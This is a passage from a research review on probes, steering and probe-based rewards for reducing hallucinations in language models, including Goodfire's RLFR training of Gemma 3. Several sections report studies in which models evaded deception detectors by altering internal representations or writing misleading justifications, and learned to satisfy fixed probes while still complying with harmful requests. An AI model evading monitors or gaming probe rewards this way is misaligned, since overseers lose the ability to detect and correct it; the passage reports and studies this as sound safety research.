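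Changing the selected neurons also did little. When Cavus and colleagues switched them off, Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. The grading counted refusals as wrong, so the model might have been guessing less rather than making more errors. In a test on medical questions, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found no reliable difference between changing the selected neurons and changing random ones.

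A signal that predicts success on one kind of task may also have little to do with recalling facts. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1 per cent of the numbers in the residual stream could predict, before a model started to answer, whether it would solve a problem. Setting the top 1 per cent to zero in one early layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy on a maths test from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, but changed its accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four points.

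### Deciding whether to answer

Steering is useful if it makes a model decline the questions it would get wrong and still answer the ones it would get right. The existing experiments mostly show that it can change how often a model declines. Brzezinka computed the average difference between Gemma 4 12B's activations for famous athletes and for unfamiliar ones, then added this direction at one layer with different strengths. Without steering, the model declined to answer questions on about 24 per cent of the famous athletes and 73 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Steering strongly towards "unfamiliar" made it decline for every famous athlete, and steering towards "familiar" made it invent fluent biographies for all the unfamiliar ones. Random directions of the same strength never caused a refusal and mostly produced garbled text.

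This control is impressive, but it applies the same push to every name. It makes the model more or less cautious overall, as an instruction in the prompt might, without giving it new information about which questions it can answer. An improvement would require using the signal differently for different names.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, tested whether steering improves these decisions in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best autoencoder feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the autoencoder had no advantage as a detector. Steering with that feature did not improve the model's refusals. Switching off 200 features at once had a much larger effect than switching off 200 random ones, but it raised wrong answers about known subjects from 62 to 77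 per cent and reduced right answers from 8 per cent to zero.

The best features for detecting something may be the wrong ones to steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features that closely match the input tend to steer poorly, while features with a strong effect on the output steer much better. Constant steering can also damage other abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), turning up a feature for refusing harmful requests lowered scores on general benchmarks, as did turning up an unrelated feature for philosophy.

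A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and use the signal to have it answer from memory when a name is familiar and search for information when it isn't. Brzezinka trained a probe to tell real names from invented ones and compared it with two methods that don't use the model's internal activations. First-word entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first word of its answer, and semantic entropy measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning. Each method ranks the questions from most to least trusted. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers among the questions ranked above a cut-off, averaged over every possible cut-off, so lower is better.

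| Gate | Bielik 11B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 97.8 | 92.2 |
| First-word entropy | 72.2 | 98.5 | 88.6 |
| Familiarity probe | 70.1 | 92.3 | 85.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 69.7 | 94.4 | 81.1 |

PLLuM is another Polish model family. The table leaves out Gemma 4 because the grading usually counted its refusals as correct. The familiarity probe did better than first-word entropy in all three models and came fairly close to semantic entropy, which requires five complete answers per question. Coming that close without generating five answers is a practical advantage, although the questions were so hard that most of the answers let through were still wrong.

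Page views are an even simpler baseline, since they require no access to the model. Brzezinka reports that, in Bielik, the probe beat a gate based only on page views, but gives scores of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views. Lower is better on this measure, so the scores contradict the reported result, and it's unclear which gate did better.

The most important comparison for developers is with refusal training, which teaches a model by example when to decline and doesn't require locating a signal. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Gemma 2's developers reported that adding examples of refusals to the training data improved its factual accuracy. Such training is clearly not universal, since Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM never declined in the 1,600 answers that Brzezinka collected from each, despite having a usable familiarity signal. Brzezinka leaves open whether steering or refusal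 training would be better at making them use that signal, and no one seems to have published a direct comparison.

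## Probes that estimate whether an answer is correct

Researchers train a correctness probe to estimate how likely a model's answer is to be right, using the activations the model computes while answering. The probe targets the answer itself, unlike a signal of familiarity with a name. Researchers need to know which layer to read and at which word, but not where the model stores the fact.

### Building a probe

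In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) fitted linear classifiers to activations from one layer and one token, as with other probes, but the labels recorded whether the model's own answers were correct. They let the model answer questions freely, left out refusals, and compared each remaining response with the known answer. They then kept the layer that worked best on held-out questions. The labels apply only to that model, since another would get different questions wrong.

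### Ranking answers and calibrating the scores

A good probe scores right answers higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, which is the same as the AUROC used for the familiarity signals. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which a user also needs to read the score as a probability.

Suppose a model names the capitals of ten countries and a probe scores each answer. (These scores are invented.)

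| Answer | Right? | Probe score | Remapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo (Japan) | Yes | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Paris (France) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Cairo (Egypt) | Yes | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Canberra (Australia) | Yes | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Istanbul (Turkey) | No | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Astana (Kazakhstan) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Toronto (Canada) | No | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Rio de Janeiro (Brazil) | No | 0.88 | 0.20 |
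| Zurich (Switzerland) | No | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Auckland (New Zealand) | No | 0.83 | 0.08 |

Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except Astana and Istanbul, so the AUC is 24/25, or 0.96. But the scores average 0.92, while only half the answers are right. Someone who trusted every answer with a score above 0.8 would accept all five mistakes.

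The standard measure of this problem is the expected calibration error. It sorts the answers into groups by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean score}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. The top five answers here have a mean score of 0.964 and are right 80 per cent of the time. The bottom five have a mean score of 0.876 and are right 20 per cent of the time. The error is therefore half of 0.164 plus half of 0.676, which is 0.42.

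The last column lowers the scores without changing their order, so the AUC is still 0.96. The two groups now average 0.80 and 0.20, which brings the calibration error to zero. Developers can fit such a remapping on a set of labelled answers, then apply it to new answers using only their scores. Improving the ranking is harder because it takes new information about which answers are right. Calibration alone isn't very useful, because a probe that gave all ten answers 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

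### Looking at the words that matter

Earlier probes mostly read the last token of the question or of the response. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may name Hartford and then write several more sentences about the city, so the last token of the response can be far from the words that make the answer right or wrong. Orgad's group tested whether it helps to read the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford". They used a language model to find these tokens and ran the experiments on ten datasets and four models, the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

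The signal was strong at the end of the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again somewhat near the end of the response. Probes usually worked best on middle and later layers. The table shows AUCs for the chat models on trivia questions and maths problems. The first two rows use the lowest score the model gave any token it wrote. For the third row, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true.

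| Method | Mistral, trivia | Llama, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score, whole response | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

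This is a direct benefit of knowing where to look, though the location is in the text, not in the weights. On trivia in Mistral, moving to the exact answer raised the probe's AUC by 0.14 and the baseline token score's by 0.12. When both methods used the exact answer, the probe led by 0.10 in Mistral and by only 0.04 in Llama. Its lead was much larger on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. There the probe scored above 0.9 in both models, while the token scores were close to chance.

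The probes transferred poorly between datasets. Orgad's group trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most AUCs were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal, because the exact-answer token score usually did as well with no training. The comparison also favoured the probes, since the researchers counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal was reversed. Transfer did work between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each specific to a kind of task, and advise caution in using trained error detectors.

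### Agreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy, one of the baselines for the familiarity probe, needs only repeated answers to the same question. It sorts them into groups with the same meaning and computes

$$-\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If eight of ten answers say Hartford and two say New Haven, the result is 0.50. Ten different answers give 2.30. If all ten agree, the result is zero, even when all ten are wrong, so the method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

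Such mistakes may be hard to detect from activations too. Orgad's group sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error from a single response. The probes' AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions where the model gave many different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 where it kept repeating one wrong answer.

They also used a correctness probe to choose among the 30 answers, which improved accuracy on all three tasks. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. These groups include questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one at least once, so a majority vote was bound to fail. The overall improvement is better evidence than these larger gains that the activations contain information the model's usual answer doesn't reflect. The researchers offer this as a diagnosis, not as a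 way to fix errors.

### Invented names in long answers

Most real answers contain many claims, some true and some invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because each has a clear beginning and end.

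The researchers started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new set, LongFact++, covers specialist topics, famous people, court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the models' answers and labelled it as supported or not. A human checker agreed with only 84 per cent of a sample of 50 labels. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, the procedure caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities.

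The simple version is a linear probe on a layer 95 per cent of the way up the network. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also trains LoRA modules in the layers below the probe, which can create a stronger signal than the one already in the model. The table shows AUCs in two Llama models, for entities in long answers and for short trivia answers. Token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities were for each next token, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave to the token it wrote.

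| Method | Long answers, 8B | Long answers, 70B | Trivia, 8B | Trivia, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On long answers, even the linear probe beat every baseline by a wide margin. It did equally well on medical questions, which it had not been trained on. But on trivia in the smaller model, token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe. The case for reading activations is therefore much stronger for long answers than for short ones, where a developer can get similar results from the token probabilities that the model already produces.

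Training on long answers also matters. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUC behind on long ones, however many examples they had, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones. The probes trained on long answers also worked on maths problems, which contain no invented names to detect. On these problems, the linear probe's AUC in the 70B model was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy, though the two were level in the 8B model. These probes transferred better than those Orgad's group tested, perhaps because their training data was much more varied.

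A probe on one model could also detect invented entities in text written by another model, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own text. The probed model didn't write this text, so the probe can't depend on a trace of how the writing model recalled the fact. It may be picking up something closer to a knowledgeable reader's reaction to a doubtful name. Probes on larger models detected invented entities better, which fits this explanation.

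An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of real entities, the best probe on the 70B model caught 72 per cent of invented ones. In an answer with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented ones and 8 of the real ones. It would miss about six invented entities, and more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the 70B model mid-answer and make it say it didn't know. On SimpleQA, the model normally attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping it more often raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but any meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this too unreliable for production. Their probes also miss errors that falsely link a real person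 to a real place, because neither name is invented.

### Why stated confidence differs from the internal signal

Users of commercial models usually can't see activations or token probabilities, but they can ask a model how confident it is. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced where this stated confidence comes from, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.12. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens had a slightly higher AUC of 0.75.

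The model seems to assess its answer before it is asked how confident it is. The assessment forms at the line break right after the answer, around layers 21 to 25, and later layers retrieve it when the model has to state its confidence as a number. This resembles the way models look up a subject's attributes at its name and extract one later. The best evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the activation at the line break with one from a question that had left the model unsure. The model then reported lower confidence in its original answer, while the same swap one token later had no effect. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, so the model is not just reporting how probable the answer's words were.

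That doesn't establish what the assessment measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models first answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw the answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that did not write out their reasoning, ratings on a scale of verbal labels separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for calibrated token probabilities. But the ratings predicted the later decision much better than correctness, by up to 0.26 in AUC. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other. The pattern in the ratings also appeared in four reasoning models.

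A model's confidence ratings could be just a noisy estimate of correctness and still predict its decisions well, if it withholds any answer it has rated below some cut-off. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the decision but was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that stated confidence is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to give its answer than of whether the answer is correct.

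*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. Linear probes could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, but the two probes used almost perpendicular directions. This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and readings along perpendicular directions can still be correlated.

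If a model has a good internal signal of correctness but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it, training or steering might bring the two closer. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that inflate stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and replaced the wrong answer with the true one. In cases where this lowered the model's confidence, they traced what changed inside the model. A small set of MLP layers and attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the inflation, and the set was largely the same across datasets.

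Steering the top ten components cut the calibration error on obscure factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. These are big improvements, but a model can reach a low calibration error by giving every answer the same low probability. Zhao and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. When Llama's calibration error was 0.02, its Brier score was 0.161. A model that is right a fifth of the time and always states 20 per cent would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.16. Slightly weaker steering gave Llama a worse calibration error of 0.06 but a better Brier score of 0.146, so the steering that gave the lowest calibration error probably made its stated probabilities somewhat worse at separating right answers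 from wrong ones. The researchers say they don't aim to beat ordinary remapping of the scores, which can also lower inflated probabilities without a search for components.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched how often its repeated answers agreed. The preregistered version failed, and a later change made the method work. Because that change came after the planned test had failed, it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

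Models may also have less hidden knowledge to report than the idea of a gap suggests. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) trained a probe on activations just before a multiple-choice answer. The probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for calibrated token probabilities. It might have done better on activations after the answer. Xu and colleagues, who mostly studied reasoning tasks, got only moderate AUCs before a model started its response, but mostly above 0.8 at the end.

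### Does the answer depend on what the probe reads?

The main doubt about correctness probes, as about any probe, is that the model's answer may not depend on what the probe detects. Kumaran and colleagues could predict from the activations at many tokens whether an answer was correct, including tokens where changing the activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested this by telling models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then accepted 41 to 89 per cent of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the role. Truth probes also gave the falsehoods higher truth scores. Removing the directions these probes read from the models' activations reduced the role's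 effect on acceptance by 0 to 13 per cent, but should have undone most of it if the answers depended on those directions. For a model whose acceptance of falsehoods had risen from 5 to 65 per cent, a 13 per cent reduction in the effect would leave it accepting 57 per cent.

Probing closer to the answer didn't help much. A probe at the position where the model produces its answer correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with the model's output, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less sure of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The models may also hold the same information in other directions or in a form that a linear probe can't read, in which case removing one direction would leave a usable copy.

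A probe that measures only a correlate of correctness can still be useful, but the correlation can break when conditions change. In the role-play, the probe rated false statements as true because the prompt had assigned a character, which would have misled anyone using it to check facts. Using a probe's score as a reward in training would be riskier still, since the model could learn to change the correlate without getting more answers right.

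Deliberate deception is harder still to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four methods: two activation probes, a classifier based on token probabilities, and a language model judge that read the written reasoning. When prompts told models to lie, all four methods worked better in more capable models, across 31 models from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both probes and the probability classifier did much worse, while the judge still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

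### Use in deployed systems

There seems to be no public account of a commercial assistant that shows users a correctness probe's score or uses it to decide whether to answer. Companies may use such probes without saying so. Outsiders can't add a probe to a closed model because they can't access its activations. They could run its answers through an open model that has a probe, but this would require running a second model.

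A company with access to its own model can run a linear probe with almost no extra computation, because the probe reads activations that the model computes anyway. Checking a long answer by web search can take several searches for every claim. The main expense of a probe is the labelled training data, but developers may be able to share it. Obeso's group found that a probe for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model worked about as well when trained on answers written by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own.

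## Training Gemma 3 with its own factuality signal as reward

A probe takes so little compute that it can score the millions of answers reinforcement learning needs. The model makes many attempts at a task, receives a score for each (the reward), and becomes more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored well. A program can compute the reward for maths or code, but checking a long factual answer takes web searches. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to get the reward from probes on the model's activations. Prasad, Watts and colleagues applied this method, called reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), to Gemma-3-12B-IT, the chat version of Gemma 3 12B.

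### One claim, from detection to reward

In one test answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission did block a merger of the two companies, but in 2019. RLFR deals with such a claim in four steps:

1. A localisation probe marks the words that make up a single checkable claim. Despite its name, it finds a claim in the text, not a fact in the model.
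2. A classification probe reads the activations across those words and estimates the probability that the claim is invented. The pipeline flags the claim if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, Gemma reads that a grader has flagged the claim in a student's text. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short continuation. Here it retracted, saying it was "not aware of a blocked Siemens acquisition" in 2005 and advising the reader to check.
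4. A reward probe estimates the probability $p$ that the continuation deals with the error properly. There is one such probe for retractions and another for corrections. A good correction would have had to supply the year 2019.

During training, the reward depends on the action:

$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\;\text{clip}(p - \lambda)$$

where clip keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. Retracting is easier than correcting, so $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions exceed 40 per cent of the total. If $p$ is 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a correction earns 0.8 and a retraction 0.455. The original Gemma also checks that each continuation is readable and specific. Unreadable ones earn −0.2 and vague ones earn nothing. Maintaining a claim never earns anything either.

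Training compares 32 attempts at the same claim and makes the better ones more likely. It ran for 360 steps of 32,768 attempts each. Before training, the model maintained 39 per cent of the false claims it was given, and only 15 per cent of its attempted corrections fixed the error.

### Where the 58 per cent comes from

The main result is 58 per cent fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts from LongFact++, the collection of requests for long factual answers. Achieving this reduction also requires running the pipeline while the model writes. Whenever the probes flag a claim, Gemma writes 32 candidate continuations. A majority vote picks the action, the reward probe picks the best candidate for that action, and the pipeline inserts it right after the flagged claim. Gemma then continues from there.

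The table shows averages of the paper's figures over three runs. "Net resolved" is the number of false claims the model properly corrected or retracted, minus the number of true claims it retracted.

| Set-up | False claims per answer | Net resolved | Overall reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no monitoring | 17.5 | – | – |
| Untrained, corrections in the text | 13.0 | 1.0 | 31 |
| Trained, corrections kept separate | 15.8 | 3.7 | 31 |
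| Trained, corrections in the text | 9.7 | 2.1 | 57 |
| Trained, corrections in the text, best of 32 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 58 |

Training alone reduced the number of false claims from 17.5 to 15.8, which accounts for 10 of the 58 points. This reduction was a side effect, since the reward applied only to the corrections, not to the original answers. Placing corrections in the text as Gemma wrote it reduced the number to 9.6, another 35 points. The corrections themselves account for the remaining 13. Choosing the best of 32 attempts added very little.

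The pipeline doesn't delete anything, so a reader still sees all 9.6 false claims in the answer. About three of them come with a proper correction or retraction, and roughly one true claim comes with a mistaken correction or retraction.

The method is limited by how many false claims the probes detect. In use, they detected only 56 per cent of the false claims (recall), though 85 per cent of the claims they flagged were false (precision). Of the false claims they detected, the model corrected 22 per cent, properly retracted 36 per cent and mishandled the other 42 per cent.

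Training also made false alarms more harmful. The untrained model stood by between 29 and 44 per cent of the true claims that the probes wrongly flagged, while the trained model stood by almost none. This is to be expected, since the training never rewards standing by a claim. Some retractions also went too far. After inventing a businessman in its account of *Eisner v. Macomber*, the model said it knew of no such tax case, although the case is a well-known US Supreme Court decision. In about 3 per cent of answers, a mistaken correction near the start derailed the rest of the answer.

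### What the training added

The untrained model already produced 31 per cent fewer hallucinations when it had the same monitoring and its own corrections in the text. This is more than half of the headline reduction. Goodfire acknowledges on its web page about *Features as Rewards* that some of the benefit comes from putting corrections in the text. Even without training, this lowered the number of false claims by about a quarter. A model that has just corrected itself is less likely to build on the mistake, and it may also become more careful in general. *Features as Rewards* doesn't test whether a simpler prompt to be careful, such as "let me check that" at random points, would have the same effect.

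Still, training raised the reduction from 31 to 57 per cent with no other change to the set-up, so it clearly contributed a lot. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used to train the two reward probes worked less well. The fine-tuned model reached a 39 per cent reduction with corrections in the text, and without them it hallucinated as much as before. Prasad and colleagues evaluated this model in only one run, but the gap is large.

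They also compared the probes with having Gemma grade its own corrections from 1 to 10, which doesn't involve reading activations. For each flagged claim, they sampled 256 attempted corrections from the untrained model and used each method to choose one. The probes' choice resolved the error in 34 per cent of cases, Gemma's own choice in 22 per cent, and a single attempt in 17 per cent. In an earlier version of the project, a model trained on Gemma's own grades ended up hallucinating more.

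This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples, while Gemma had only a prompt. A fairer baseline would be a model that reads the text and was trained on the same grades. *HARPO* (October 2026) does roughly this, using public datasets to turn Qwen3-4B into a reward model that detects hallucinations in text. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* instead has the model break its answers into single facts and check them against external sources, according to its abstract. Nobody seems to have compared either method directly with RLFR.

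The probes in RLFR, like other correctness probes, work without information about where the model stores a fact. They read activations at layers 20 and 30 of 48, regardless of which weights supplied the answer.

### Gemini as teacher and examiner

The factuality signal is only partly Gemma's own. The probes use only Gemma's activations, but they were trained to predict verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini extracted about five million claims from Gemma's answers and checked them by web search. It found 65 per cent supported and 23 per cent unsupported, and could not settle the rest. It also graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions.

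Gemini then judged the final results with the same prompts and tools, so any error it makes consistently would count as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which helps, but some of the verdicts look generous. For example, Gemma cited a study by "Weinberg et al. (2010)" on cancer cells, and its correction was that no such study existed and that numerous studies supported the general idea. Gemini graded this as fixed. The correction is true, but it doesn't give the reader a real study to consult.

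The saving over using Gemini for the rewards depends on which costs are included. For the first 300 steps, computing the rewards took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors, which cost about $3,818 at $2.40 an hour each. Gemini would have needed a web search for each of about 9.8 million attempts. At $35 per thousand searches, the searches alone would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much, excluding any charge for the model itself.

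Neither figure includes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Gemini checked each claim twice, in batches of ten, and graded the corrections one by one. At one paid search per request, the labels would have cost roughly $60,000. With that rough estimate included, the saving for a single run is closer to fivefold than ninetyfold, although a developer could reuse the labels for further runs.

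Side effects seem to have been small. The score on MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on the other nine benchmarks changed by a point or less. But the researchers measured only 23.3 for the original Gemma on one set of maths problems, compared with the 83.8 that Google reports, so their set-up probably wouldn't have detected much damage there.

A model can also avoid false claims by making fewer claims. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's answers became much shorter within a few steps when a judge that reads the text rewarded only factual support. RLFR avoided this problem. The trained Gemma made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, or 59.1 with corrections in the text, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 50.9 per cent of the time.

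### Does training spoil the probe as a monitor?

Developers may want to use the same kind of probe to audit a finished model, but if they also train on the probe's score, the model might learn to fool it. Some safety researchers call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this objection to Goodfire and argues that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

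To prevent the student model from raising its reward just by rearranging its own activations, Goodfire computes the reward using a frozen copy of the original Gemma. During training, the copy processes the student's text, and the probes read the copy's activations. The student can therefore raise its reward only by writing something different.

The model could still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models against deception detectors in a coding task. Some models evaded the detectors by changing their internal representations, and others by writing justifications that got deceptive text past them. A strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, combined with the detector's penalty, could suppress both. RLFR also penalizes drift, in addition to the readability checks.

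The probes kept working in Goodfire's experiment. The detection probes caught about 61 per cent of false claims in the trained model's answers when reading its own activations, compared with 62 per cent in the untrained model's. The reward probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the trained model or the original. The second result is more relevant, because the detection probes never supplied a reward and so training did not push the model to evade them. Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change these results.

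Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, defends this kind of work as research. Nanda grants that training might break auditing tools, but considers this an open empirical question and adds that interpretability hasn't yet proved itself as an audit. One respondent points out that an ordinary reward model is already much like a probe on the last layer. Another objects that training on internals may hide bad behaviour without removing it, and that developers then have nothing deeper to check. Goodfire's founders, interviewed for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, agree that their methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

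Nanda was more worried about retraining a probe repeatedly during training, since this might produce a model that no probe can read. That did not happen in a September 2026 study from Zurich and Tübingen, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Unlike in Goodfire's set-up, the probes read the student's own activations and the training gradient passes through them. When the researchers kept the probes fixed, the models quickly learned to satisfy them and went on complying with harmful requests. When they updated the probes after every step, the models' behaviour changed. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. Newly trained probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly.

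The results were more mixed for harmful requests. The models rarely refused outright, and many of their responses were garbled or changed the subject. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A probe can push a model away from something without specifying a good answer. RLFR partly avoids this problem because its reward probes were trained on examples of good corrections.

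Goodfire has since used internal signals to remove unwanted lessons from training data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract a concept's score from the ordinary reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ expresses the concept. They rewrote 5 per cent of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B so that the model would pick up traits such as overconfidence. Subtracting the score during training greatly reduced them. However, sounding less confident is not the same as being right more often.

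### Attention signals as a reward for retrieval agents

A system that retrieves documents can also make things up, by adding details that the documents don't contain. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, used an internal signal against this in October. Their system has three agents, which rewrite the question, select passages and write the answer. All three are the same frozen model with different LoRA modules, and they share one reward:

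$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.08\,H$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures how many words the answer shares with the reference answer, and $H$ estimates the risk of hallucination. A small network called the critic computes $H$ from the lengths of the output vectors of selected attention heads while the model generates text. Jia and colleagues chose heads for which these lengths best separated true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They kept the critic fixed during training.

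RAGTruth is a set of questions with supporting passages. For all three models, a smaller share of answers to these questions contained an unsupported claim than with the best earlier multi-agent system.

| Model | Best earlier system (%) | With the attention signal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.98 | 21.24 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.27 | 24.65 |
| Llama2-13B | 31.03 | 27.69 |

It's hard to say how much of this is due to the critic. When the researchers removed it, they reported the effect on the usual accuracy scores but not on hallucination. They also shuffled the values of $H$ among the answers in each batch, so that the penalties no longer matched the answers. The word-overlap score on RAGTruth was 44.4 without the critic, 46.2 with shuffled penalties and 47.9 with the real ones, so about half of the gain appeared even with shuffled penalties. But recall fell from 43.8 without the critic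 to 38.2 with shuffled penalties, and rose to 48.1 with the real ones, so the signal seems to carry some information. The researchers report no test with randomly chosen heads, which would show whether the choice of heads mattered.

The critic is also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.76 on TruthfulQA, and it learned what false answers look like rather than how to check whether a passage supports an answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question was how the wife of a Russian grand duke died, and none of the selected passages gave a cause. The system answered "not mentioned", which was faithful to those passages, and the critic penalised it. Jia and colleagues present this as the critic catching a bad output, because the reference answer was a stroke, but penalising a faithful answer teaches the system to guess.
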